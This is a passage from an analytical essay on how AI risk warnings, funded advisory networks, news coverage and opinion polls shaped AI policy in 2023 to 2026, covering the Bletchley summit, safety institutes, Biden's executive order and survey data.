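Attendance was uncertain until late. Gill, of the Institute for Government, wrote on the day of the speech that US Vice President Kamala Harris had only just confirmed she would attend. Gill added that critics disliked the narrow guest list and the "doom-laden focus" on hypothetical risks. Members of Sunak's party objected to inviting China, but his team thought an agreement without China would mean much less, and a Chinese delegation attended.

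The main result was the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed on 1 November. They included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and New Zealand joined a year later. The declaration covers four main points:

- AI offers great opportunities, but already poses risks in areas such as housing, employment, health and justice.
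- Frontier models pose particular risks, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, through deliberate misuse or through problems of control. They have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".
- Companies that develop unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, including by testing them.
- Governments will work together to identify the risks, build a shared scientific understanding of them and develop their own policies.

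The declaration uses the word "catastrophic", as Sunak wanted, but does not mention extinction or existential risk. It also contains no licensing requirement, compute threshold or duty to report. Governments "encourage" companies to be transparent about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, and recognise that national approaches may differ. This flexibility probably helps explain why the United States and China could both sign.

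On the summit's second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU agreed with ten company participants, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, on the importance of working together on safety tests, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China, Brazil, India and Indonesia signed only the broader declaration, although the Carnegie Endowment (2023) credited Britain with getting them to sign a joint commitment on testing before deployment.

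Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute during the summit and, in a speech at the US embassy, urged action on "the full spectrum" of AI risks, meaning present harms as well as catastrophic attacks, as Quartz reported. According to ITPro Today, the summit highlighted diverging priorities, with Sunak concentrating on doomsday scenarios.

The summit led to two safety institutes, an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio and a promise to meet again. It did not create an inspectorate or any binding rules, and Quartz noted that binding regulation had never been a goal. The Institute for Government titled its assessment *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, was more cautious, describing the progress as "limited, but meaningful" and noting that there were few details about the promised access to models.

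In May 2023 the best-known proposal was an international inspectorate, the model that would take the most power from governments and companies, but by November governments had chosen the forms that took the least. The warnings may have greatly affected what leaders were prepared to discuss and sign, but there is no sign at Bletchley that they led any government to accept an outside authority over its AI companies.

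### Crisis framing and whose voices counted

Two academic studies examine how governments came to see AI in this way. Cheung uses idea-focused policy analysis to study how people described the problem and how this changed what policymakers did. She traces Britain's change of approach to the talk of "existential threats" that followed the release of well-known generative models in late 2022 and early 2023. She argues that setting the agenda for digital policy is becoming an important kind of power in itself.

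Her findings fit the idea that ChatGPT influenced policy partly through the warnings. But an analysis of ideas can't easily show what ministers would have done if they had been given a different description, or none. Sunak's speeches would look much the same whether he sincerely adopted the language of threat or used it to justify a summit he wanted anyway.

In *Governance fix?*, Ulnicane (2024) examines who had influence in three early international responses to generative AI: the G7's Hiroshima process, reports by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the Bletchley summit. She draws on research into how policymakers frame problems and how societies govern new technologies. She finds several overlapping centres of decision-making that cooperate with each other but are dominated by a few rich countries. The discussions focused mostly on managing risks and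 largely neglected what the technology is for and who should decide its direction. The public had only a small role.

Ulnicane calls it a paradox that few people had a say in governing ChatGPT, a tool that "everyone can play around" with. She describes the result as a "governance fix", a narrow and technical answer to a political question. She would prefer governments to use their power to involve the public and to counterbalance the large technology companies.

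The Bletchley documents partly support her. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India, Indonesia and Brazil all endorsed the declaration, so the summit was not only a meeting of rich countries. But the testing agreement, which had more practical content, included only high-income countries and the companies that built or hosted the models. A discussion published by the European University Institute makes a related criticism, arguing that questions about who defines the agenda for frontier AI and who controls its production go deeper than the testing that took up so much of the summit.

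Her study also poses a problem for people who believe the warnings, because the researchers could have been right about the danger and still have narrowed the debate. If they persuaded governments to concentrate on a few severe risks, they also helped decide who seemed qualified to discuss those risks.

### Testing institutes since 2023

The British institute relied on companies to grant access voluntarily, and nobody had defined the "early or priority access" that Sunak announced in June 2023. Time reports that officials first asked for the models' weights, which would have allowed deeper study than asking a model questions. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, and the government dropped the request, which officials privately conceded had been a mistake.

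The two sides also disagreed about privacy, because a company's staff might watch tests run on its own computers and then train a model to pass them. They agreed that the companies would not keep logs of the tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves, and that the testers would not enter classified information. To find out whether a model could help with a dangerous virus, testers could ask it about a harmless one that required the same skills.

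By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. British and American testers found that people could "routinely" get around the safeguards on a version of Claude. The institute had about ten times the budget of its American counterpart and had hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was among those OpenAI had thanked for help with *Governance of superintelligence*.

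The UK's AI Safety Institute had no power to demand access to models or stop a release, and it often kept its findings confidential. It also could not certify a model as safe, because testing can't rule out every danger. Unlike IAEA inspectors, who work under a treaty, its testers depended on the companies' goodwill. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told Time that it was hard to avoid wanting good relations with the companies "in a purely voluntary regime". Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but Ritchie and colleagues found in 2025 that it had not yet introduced them.

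Other countries followed the UK in setting up AI safety institutes. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Rachovitsa, 2025) lists seven more, in the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India, and an international network that began in 2024. By 2026 Germany, Brazil, Israel and China had institutes too, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. CEPA warned that companies could face a confusing patchwork of tests if each government developed its own standards.

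Britain and the United States, which had started the movement, later dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and said it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025). Hogarth, by then its chair, insisted that security had been its focus from the start. That is only partly true, since Sunak had also asked it to look at bias and the manipulation of public opinion. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and the United States did not take part in the network's second and third joint tests.

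Rachovitsa sees these changes as a sharp turn away from AI safety. The changes cut much of what critics of the extinction statement cared about, such as work on discrimination, but research on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons continued. The part of the agenda that survived best was therefore close to what the 2023 warnings had emphasised.

In 2026 governments were still getting early access to new models by agreement. Olson (2026) wrote in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* that Microsoft, Google's parent company and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to let American officials test new models for security risks, but argued that Britain was better placed to do the testing.

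### Later summits and the UN scientific panel

The summits continued, but safety became less prominent. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to identify and manage the risks of their most advanced models, and Bengio's group presented a draft of its scientific report. Britain and the United States signed the Seoul declaration, but China did not. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement, while Britain and the United States refused. The organisers called the Paris meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called the next one, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit.

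The scientific report came closer to Sunak's idea of an IPCC for AI. About 100 experts contributed to the full 2025 version, with advisers from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. It covers malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and wider risks to society, such as job losses and market concentration. Unlike the IPCC, it began as a project of one government, which supplied its staff.

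The UN created its own panel more slowly. Guterres appointed an advisory group in October 2023, and a year later it recommended a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, but did not recommend creating a new agency immediately. The General Assembly agreed to set up both in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with the United States voting against. The panel can summarise evidence, but it cannot inspect companies or tell governments what to do.

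The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the first AI treaty. The treaty, a convention on AI, human rights and democracy, opened for signature in 2024. Britain's Alan Turing Institute had been working with the Council since 2020, so the project predates ChatGPT and the warnings.

Nobody had created an inspectorate for AI by late 2026. In March 2026, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* described international AI governance as "at risk of failure" because of rivalry between states, weak institutions and the gap between governments and private companies. It argued that a crisis might finally lead governments to coordinate.

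## What officials and reporters say moved Washington

When President Biden's aides explained why he acted on AI in 2023, they cited fake images, voice cloning, regret over social media and a Tom Cruise film. In the main news reports from the week he signed the executive order, none of them mentioned the pause letter or the extinction statement. Reporters who investigated Congress found that a philanthropic funder was paying for advisers in offices that worked on AI bills, an arrangement the aides had not discussed.

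### Fake images, a film and a former president

The fullest account from the time is an Associated Press story by Boak and O'Brien (2023), *Biden signing new AI order*. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, told them that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". The president had seen AI-generated pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard voice cloning, which can turn three seconds of speech into a fake conversation. This led him to prioritise labelling AI-generated material. He also worried about scammers who phone older people in the voice of a relative. Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, recalled Biden saying they could not move "at a normal government pace". Biden thought the government had acted too late on social media.

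Biden also talked to scientists, but the two conversations in the story were about AI's benefits. A Nobel Prize-winning physicist told him how AI could help explain the origins of the universe, and another scientist showed him how it could model extreme floods.

Reed also described a weekend at Camp David when he and Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. If Biden had not been concerned already, Reed said, he then saw "plenty more to worry about". Two days later, Fortune published Hagy and Jones (2023), *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden’s new order*, a much stronger claim than Reed had made. The film opened in American cinemas in July 2023, about two months after the White House began asking AI companies for safety pledges, so it can only have added to an existing worry.

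An earlier demonstration probably mattered more. In April, aides showed Biden how ChatGPT worked and played him deepfake videos of himself, ABC News reported (Landers and Barr 2023, *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*). According to NBC News (*Biden quietly tapped Obama to help shape his AI strategy*), the chatbot summarised a Supreme Court case for a first grader, then for a young lawyer, then as Bruce Springsteen lyrics. An official said of Biden that the demonstration "deepened his conviction" to move fast.

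A *Wired* profile of Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, puts such a demonstration in March. The newsletter Ben's Bites quotes the profile's explanation for everything that followed, "because ChatGPT had stunned the world". NBC places the demonstration some weeks after a 21 March ceremony at which Biden had joked with Springsteen about the case, so April is more likely, unless there were two demonstrations. The pause letter came out in late March, so it could have encouraged aides to brief the president in April, although none of them said so.

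Former President Obama also advised the White House for five months, according to aides to him and President Biden. Their teams were in touch about a dozen times. Obama met company leaders and Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, and urged the companies to consider bias and discrimination as well as national security. He too gave social media as his reason, writing that its creators had "failed to anticipate the harm their tools could do". NBC dates the two presidents' cooperation to a phone call in June 2023, but the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months* (2023) says they had discussed AI in 2022. If so, the warnings of 2023 can't have started Obama's interest.

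Ben Buchanan became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023. A year later, in Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024), he recalled Biden saying that a deepfake of himself had been "a catalyzing thing". He also stressed that the administration had worked on AI since 2021. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he cited the AI Bill of Rights and the chip controls as examples of policies that came before ChatGPT.

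| Witness | Causes named | Closest reference to the researchers' warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Reed, 2023 | Fake images, AI poetry, voice cloning, the film | The film's rogue AI |
| Zients, 2023 | Speed of the technology, social media, Obama's advice | Scientists, among the experts consulted |
| Other aides to Biden and Obama, 2023 | ChatGPT demonstration, deepfakes, social media, the two presidents' talks | Academics and researchers Obama spoke to |
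| Buchanan, 2024 | Speed of the technology, private control of it, the deepfake, the companies' pledges | A conversation with Elon Musk |

Buchanan brought up Musk's visit to the White House only after the interviewer asked about "doomsdayers". Musk had signed the pause letter, but he also ran an AI company, and Buchanan said officials had talked to him as they would to any other company.

These explanations fit much of the executive order. Its opening, in the Federal Register text, lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, reduced competition and risks to national security. The aides' stories help explain why Biden wanted an order quickly, and his alarm at a fake picture of his dog could explain a call for watermarks. But the stories don't explain why the order requires reports on training runs above 10^26 operations, or why it mentions models that evade human control.

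### How the voluntary commitments led to a legal duty

In May 2023, the White House invited the chief executives of leading AI companies to discuss voluntary commitments. That month, Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, was urging companies to consider watermarking, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. Aides said Obama then helped prepare the companies to accept testing before release.

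On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged to let independent testers check new systems for security threats, bias and discrimination before release, to publish reports on their testing, and to work on watermarks. Buchanan said the idea for the reports came from civil society. Eight more companies joined later.

The White House had little power to make the companies keep these promises. WFDD, a public radio station, reported that there was no exact plan for holding them to account. Jim Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, was sceptical in Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023), saying that social media companies had offered "a lot of lip service". Zients drew a similar lesson from social media. He said the administration would ask Congress for the authority to make the commitments last, according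 to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023).

Congress did not provide the authority, so the White House used the Defense Production Act. The companies had already promised to test their models, and the executive order required the largest developers to give the government their results. An official had told reporters about the coming order on the same day the companies made their pledges, before the government could see whether the pledges worked.

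Buchanan said on The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025) that it was "simply not true" that the labs had asked for the reporting requirement. He said they had not known it was coming and "weren't all thrilled". He was defending his own policy, but the requirement would also have been an odd thing to lobby for. By his account, some chief executives estimated that complying took one day of an employee's work, which would hardly keep a rival out of the market.

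He also said the labs had never lobbied him for particular policies, but had told him that very powerful AI would arrive sooner than officials thought and that the government should get ready. Sam Altman asked the Senate to require licences in the same month as the White House meeting, so at least one company was making specific requests elsewhere. A general warning from a company can also influence policy. If officials heard this from the labs, the companies were giving them much the same message as the researchers, but in private and with far better access.

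### The fellows paid through Open Philanthropy

On 13 October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million that year for the first group of fellows. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay for such fellows.

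| Placement | What Politico learned about the fellow's work |
|---|---|
| Senator Richard Blumenthal | AI; the fellow came straight from OpenAI, and the office would not say whether he or she worked on licensing |
| Senator Martin Heinrich | AI, under the supervision of senior staff |
| Senator Mike Rounds | AI; the office did not comment |
| Senator Todd Young | Biosecurity, with "limited involvement" in AI policy |
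| House Science Committee | AI, under the direction of policy staff |
| Senate Commerce Committee | Mostly the CHIPS and Science Act; the committee later hired the fellow |

Heinrich, Rounds and Young were Schumer's main partners on AI legislation. Current and former fellows also worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at think tanks including RAND. Open Philanthropy said on its website that fellows would help draft legislation. At least two fellows attended Schumer's first AI forum.

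Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest because of Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was paying. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for licences that only a few companies could afford.

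Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the organisation played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that neither it nor its grantees were acting for financial gain. He argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies and so help smaller ones. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme did not pursue particular policies, select people for their belief in long-term risks or direct them to particular offices. Both pointed out that other organisations fund technology fellows in Congress. However, an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview.

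Politico also found more direct lobbying. On 19 April 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed AI licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the email's recipients to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesman confirmed the email and said the document was not yet final. Staff had therefore seen a licensing plan about a month after the date on the pause letter and almost four weeks before Altman proposed licences to the Senate.

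The email is better evidence than the list of fellows because it shows someone promoting a specific policy, but it doesn't show that any senator changed position because of it. People with ties to Open Philanthropy also didn't all promote the same policy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

### Pressure from civil rights and labour groups

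Other groups wanted the White House to focus on harms that AI was already causing. Boak and O'Brien report "significant pressure from Democratic allies", including unions and civil rights organisations. The American Civil Liberties Union met officials to argue that algorithmic tools should "work for all of us and not just a few". In June, Biden met civil society advocates at a San Francisco hotel and told them to take as long as they needed.

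Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the AI Bill of Rights, was particularly concerned about facial recognition and the use of AI by police and at the border. The executive order's passages on discrimination and workers closely follow these groups' concerns. They also continued existing policy, since Buchanan described the order as making the AI Bill of Rights more concrete.

In late September 2023, the ACLU, Public Citizen, the Algorithmic Justice League and Data for Black Lives held a briefing in Congress on civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji thought this loose alliance was no match for Open Philanthropy's network, whose members were "so organized" and so alike in their views. That may have been true in Congress, but at the White House the groups got a great deal of text into an order that also included a reporting requirement for frontier models.

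### Sacks's charge that donors manufactured public fear

In November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of manufacturing Americans' distrust of AI, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk. She calculated that a few donors, chiefly Dustin Moskovitz through Open Philanthropy, had spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing that risk. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States.

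The poll doesn't show what caused the difference. China and the United States differ in their media, politics and recent economic growth, as well as in how much these donors spent in each country. The $1 billion includes research, so it is not an advertising budget.

Open Philanthropy answered that AI had enormous potential but also posed unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum". Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied more directly that most people worry about cheating in school, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers the donors emphasise. A campaign about human extinction is unlikely to have caused those worries.

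Weiss-Blatt's narrower claim, that the movement was "top down", is more convincing. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, also describes an "elite-led project" with close ties to large donors. But an elite can lead a movement without having created the public's fears. Officials might also have listened to the movement when few voters cared.

### How reliable the insiders are

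Presidential aides have good reason to describe a curious president who saw the danger for himself. Boak and O'Brien's story calls Biden "profoundly curious" about AI and reports that a 30-minute meeting on the order ran to 70 minutes. Saying that the White House had responded to an open letter would have been less flattering, especially one asking for a pause that Biden never supported. The aides' silence about the warnings is therefore only weak evidence that the warnings had no influence.

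Aides' silence about the warnings is only weak evidence that the warnings did not matter, as some hypothetical numbers illustrate. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that aides would not mention the warnings if they had mattered, and a 95 per cent chance if they had not. Someone who first thought both possibilities equally likely should, after hearing no mention of the warnings, still give them a 39 per cent chance of having mattered.

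Later jobs can also influence what people remember or emphasise, and Reed went on to run the AI programme at Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's safety. But older evidence suggests his concern about social media was real. Politico's *Bruce Reed, summoner of the techlash* (2021) describes a contentious meeting that he and Steyer had at Facebook's headquarters in March 2018 about privacy and protecting children. The article came out more than a year before ChatGPT, so nobody could have invented the story to justify the order.

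Reporters can document access more easily than influence. Politico could establish where the fellows worked, but not what would have happened without them. Schumer wrote the Senate's May 2024 AI roadmap with Heinrich, Rounds and Young. All three had had Horizon fellows, but the roadmap did not recommend licensing. Blumenthal did propose licences, but he had also heard Altman, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argue for them in public. Repetition can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Fortune (2023) summarised Politico's findings, and The Daily Beast's *Biden Reportedly Asked Obama to Help With AI Plan* summarised NBC's, but neither was a separate investigation.

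Influence is easier to establish when a decision changes abruptly. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an executive order the next day. The signing did not take place, and two anonymous officials blamed a phone call from Sacks to the president, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026). The officials may have belonged to a rival camp, and the White House released a version of the order 12 days later. Even so, their account is stronger evidence of influence than anything the insiders said about 2023, because none of the insiders described a decision that Biden reversed after hearing a particular argument.

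### How the network and the warnings could depend on each other

A quiet network of specialists can give a senator's staff a detailed bill, but the senator also needs a reason to spend time on it and some protection from ridicule, which public warnings can provide. The warnings had few details, though, and needed people who could turn them into law. The journalist Ezra Klein told the 80,000 Hours podcast that policy ideas need to be where other people can reach them, "on the shelf, not in your drawer". Alstott says congressional staff already had his licensing plan when Altman testified in May, two weeks before the extinction statement came out.

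Funded networks and researchers' warnings also overlap as explanations for 2023, because the same money supported both. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in late 2022, some months before the centre organised the extinction statement. The grant helped pay for an organisation that could collect signatures, though it doesn't explain why Geoffrey Hinton or Bengio signed.

The network was probably not enough by itself to get licences for AI models onto the Senate's agenda, because it had existed for years without doing so. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. Campos and Schiff say the movement went from a niche to the mainstream after generative AI became popular with the public.

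## News coverage and opinion surveys before and after ChatGPT

Researchers collected counts of news articles and polls that repeated the same question around the time of ChatGPT's release. They found that coverage of AI grew at least fivefold within six months, that Americans became more worried about AI, and that support for regulation rose in both parties. These measures don't depend on anyone's memory, unlike the accounts of presidential aides, who can leave things out or remember them differently later.

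Identifying causes from such data is much harder. If polled support rises from 40 per cent in November to 55 per cent in June, the difference reflects everything that happened between the two dates. Separating the effects of two events requires a poll taken between them. Even then, a delayed effect of the first event can be mistaken for an effect of the second. Many people first tried ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, so a rise in concern after the pause letter could have been a delayed effect of the chatbot. A sudden jump within days of the letter, well above the existing trend, would be stronger evidence that the letter caused it.

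### When news coverage took off

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The average rose from 132 articles a month to 842, a little over sixfold, though their abstract calls the increase tenfold. They found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the true increase could be smaller. They also left out subscription sites such as the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, which officials in Washington are especially likely to read.

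Some outlets had barely covered AI before. Only about 1 per cent of the Fox News articles in the collection came from the first six months. But coverage also grew more than sixfold at Forbes, which had written more about AI than any of the other sites.

Sanguinetti and Palomo's *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a study of ten American and European newspapers, counted 273 headlines about AI in the six months before ChatGPT's release and 1,409 in the six months after. The monthly count was 44 in November 2022, about the average for the earlier period, and then rose every month to reach 446 in May 2023.

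May accounts for almost a third of the headlines that followed ChatGPT's release. That month, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google became public, Sam Altman testified to the Senate, and the statement on extinction risk from AI was published on 30 May. ChatGPT evidently started the growth in coverage, but these later events probably helped sustain it.

The growth was also slow to start. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University examined online and television news for CJR's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* and found that online coverage only picked up in January and February 2023, about two months after the release. In those weeks BuzzFeed said it would use ChatGPT to produce content, Microsoft built a chatbot into its Bing search engine, and Google announced a rival called Bard. Television stations began running stories about chatbots almost daily, and the business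 channel CNBC ran the most. Competition between companies had made AI a major news story well before the pause letter.

### How much of the coverage was about danger

Ryazanov and colleagues also studied how the articles described AI. They used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes and the part each person or thing plays in it. In a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images, for example, it labels the situation as a warning and the artists as the speakers. The researchers selected the labels related to danger, then read 400 sentences with those labels, half from before the release and half from after. Two people classified each sentence, which is why some results below are ranges.

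| Measure | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with danger-related language | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger-related sentences in which AI is the source of the danger | 31–35% | 64–67.5% |
| Danger-related sentences with a broad or unspecified threat from AI | 13–16% | 28–30.5% |
| Articles mentioning artificial general intelligence (AGI) | about 1.9% | about 1.9% |

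The tone of coverage did change, but much less than its volume. A typical reader saw far more about the dangers of AI mainly because there was far more coverage of AI. Multiplying the first two rows gives about 50 articles a month with danger-related language before the release and about 380 after, roughly 7.6 times as many. If the tone had not changed, the growth in coverage would still have produced a 6.4-fold increase.

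The share of warnings, which the software recognised almost entirely from forms of the verb "to warn", tripled, and the raw count rose from 37 to 845. The increase is consistent with the pause letter and Hinton's interviews getting a lot of attention, but the researchers pooled all six months after the release, so it isn't clear from the figures whether the warnings came in December or May. The data also end on 31 May, one day after the extinction statement, so they can't be used to measure its effect.

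Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to specific misuses, such as fraud and abuse, and secondly to vague references to "AI risks" or "AI dangers". By my calculation from the two readers' figures, such broad threats account for between 40 and 52 per cent of the increase in sentences that present AI as the danger. Scientists' warnings might well have produced that part of the increase. The rest concerned problems such as exam cheating and more convincing email scams, which were apparent without those warnings.

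The flat share for AGI is surprising if the warnings dominated the news, although the number of articles mentioning it rose from 15 to 100. In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk" and found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, with a clear rise from about 2017. She describes an explosion of talk about existential risk in 2023 and connects it with Hinton, the pause letter and the extinction statement. The two findings are compatible, because a journalist can report a warning about extinction without using the term AGI, and because Nerlich searched on 8 June, so her results included the first week of coverage of the statement.

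News reports compared AI with nuclear weapons years before the warnings of 2023, so the comparison can't be used to trace the influence of those warnings. Nerlich found press reports from 2015 in which Elon Musk called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* examined three newspapers from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, from June 2020 to September 2023, and found that comparisons with nuclear weapons or climate change were common in all three.

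Sanguinetti and Palomo tried to measure alarm more directly, with an index of "AI anxiety" in headlines. It combines nine features, including verbs that treat AI as a person, references to the future, and threats such as AI escaping human control. After ChatGPT's release the index rose 61 per cent in regional newspapers but fell 7 per cent in national ones. In both groups it began to decline in March, the month of the pause letter, which does not fit well with the idea that the letter set off a panic in the press. But the index also counts pronouns and easy words, because these are typical of clickbait, so a sober headline about extinction could score lower than a silly one about a chatbot. The index also has rather low internal consistency by the usual statistical standard.

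### Scientists, politicians and company chiefs

After ChatGPT's release, quoted or reported statements made up a larger share of the articles' text, and references to people in leading positions became about 1.7 times as common. Ryazanov and colleagues conclude that experts and leaders had a bigger role in the discussion. However, their category of leaders includes company executives as well as presidents and legislators, and they did not count how many of the people quoted were scientists. They suspect that ChatGPT, as a commercial product, worsened an existing bias towards the industry's point of view.

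*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI in leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and non-governmental organisations 10. Academics and company staff wrote the other four together. The number of pieces rose sharply from January 2023.

The researchers conclude that academics, not politicians, led the Swedish debate. This fits the idea that scientists put AI on the agenda, but most of the articles were not about extinction. The biggest increase after ChatGPT was in articles on short-term risks such as bias and unreliable systems. None of the politicians or computer scientists wrote about long-term risk. A few mathematicians, economists and philosophers wrote most of the academic articles on it, and one mathematician wrote four.

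Academics also have an advantage on opinion pages. A minister who wants to influence AI policy can instead give a speech or introduce a bill, and Sweden's most important AI legislation was being negotiated in Brussels.

### Local officials and bills in Congress

Most surveys from this period cover the general public. An exception is *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which asked elected officials in American counties, towns and cities whether the government should regulate AI. It surveyed 524 officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023, and asked both groups this question.

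| Officials who agreed | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 6 points in the first row, so the 18-point rise is unlikely to be sampling error. Whether the rise was larger among Republicans is less certain, because the difference between the parties' increases was not statistically significant. Still, by 2023 a Republican official who supported regulating AI held the majority view among Republicans, which is close to what people mean by a shift in the Overton window.

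Hatz and colleagues also asked about 15 specific policies, but licensing and compute thresholds were not among them:

- Work, tax and welfare: retraining, wage subsidies, a universal basic income, a stronger safety net, higher corporate taxes and a tax on robots.
- Particular uses of AI: bias audits for hiring software, stricter requirements for AI in parole and sentencing, a ban on facial recognition by police, and federal rules for local governments' own systems.
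- The industry and its products: data privacy, antitrust, immigration reform for AI developers, subsidies for chips and AI hardware, and regulation to make sure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair.

The last of these is closest to the proposals for frontier models, and 72 per cent of officials across the two years supported it. A licence could achieve it, but so could ordinary product-safety law.

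Support for the specific policies did not change significantly between the two years. Officials may have come to feel that something should be done about AI without changing their minds about what. But the survey was not well suited to testing this, because each official saw only five of the 15 policies. That left around 170 answers per policy in each year, too few to reliably detect a change of less than about 10 points.

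The timing of the surveys also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the extinction statement. The 2022 survey came before ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey took place during the weeks of Altman's testimony and the statement. Some officials presumably answered before the statement came out on 30 May and others after it. Comparing those two groups could have given a rough test of its effect, but Hatz and colleagues compared only the full 2022 and 2023 results. They acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences. The officials surveyed also did not write the executive order, and 57 per cent thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

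In Congress, the number of bills related to AI rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, according to figures that Hatz and colleagues cite. State legislators introduced 191, more than five times as many as the year before, and enacted 14. Part of the increase in Congress is probably because 2023 was the first year of a two-year Congress. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so members tend to introduce more of them in the first year. Many of the state laws dealt with elections, privacy or police use of AI, so a large total is evidence of attention to AI in general, not of support for licensing.

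### National polls

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asked Americans in three successive years whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023) gives the earlier results.

| | 2021 | December 2022 | August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
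| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% |

The 14-point rise in concern is too large to be sampling error, since the 2023 survey had 11,201 respondents. Most of the rise came from people who would previously have described their feelings as mixed. People who had newly heard of AI could account for at most half of it, because Voicebot.ai's *Increased AI Usage Concerns Far More Than It Excites* reports that the share who had heard at least something about AI rose by only 7 points between the last two surveys, from 83 to 90 per cent.

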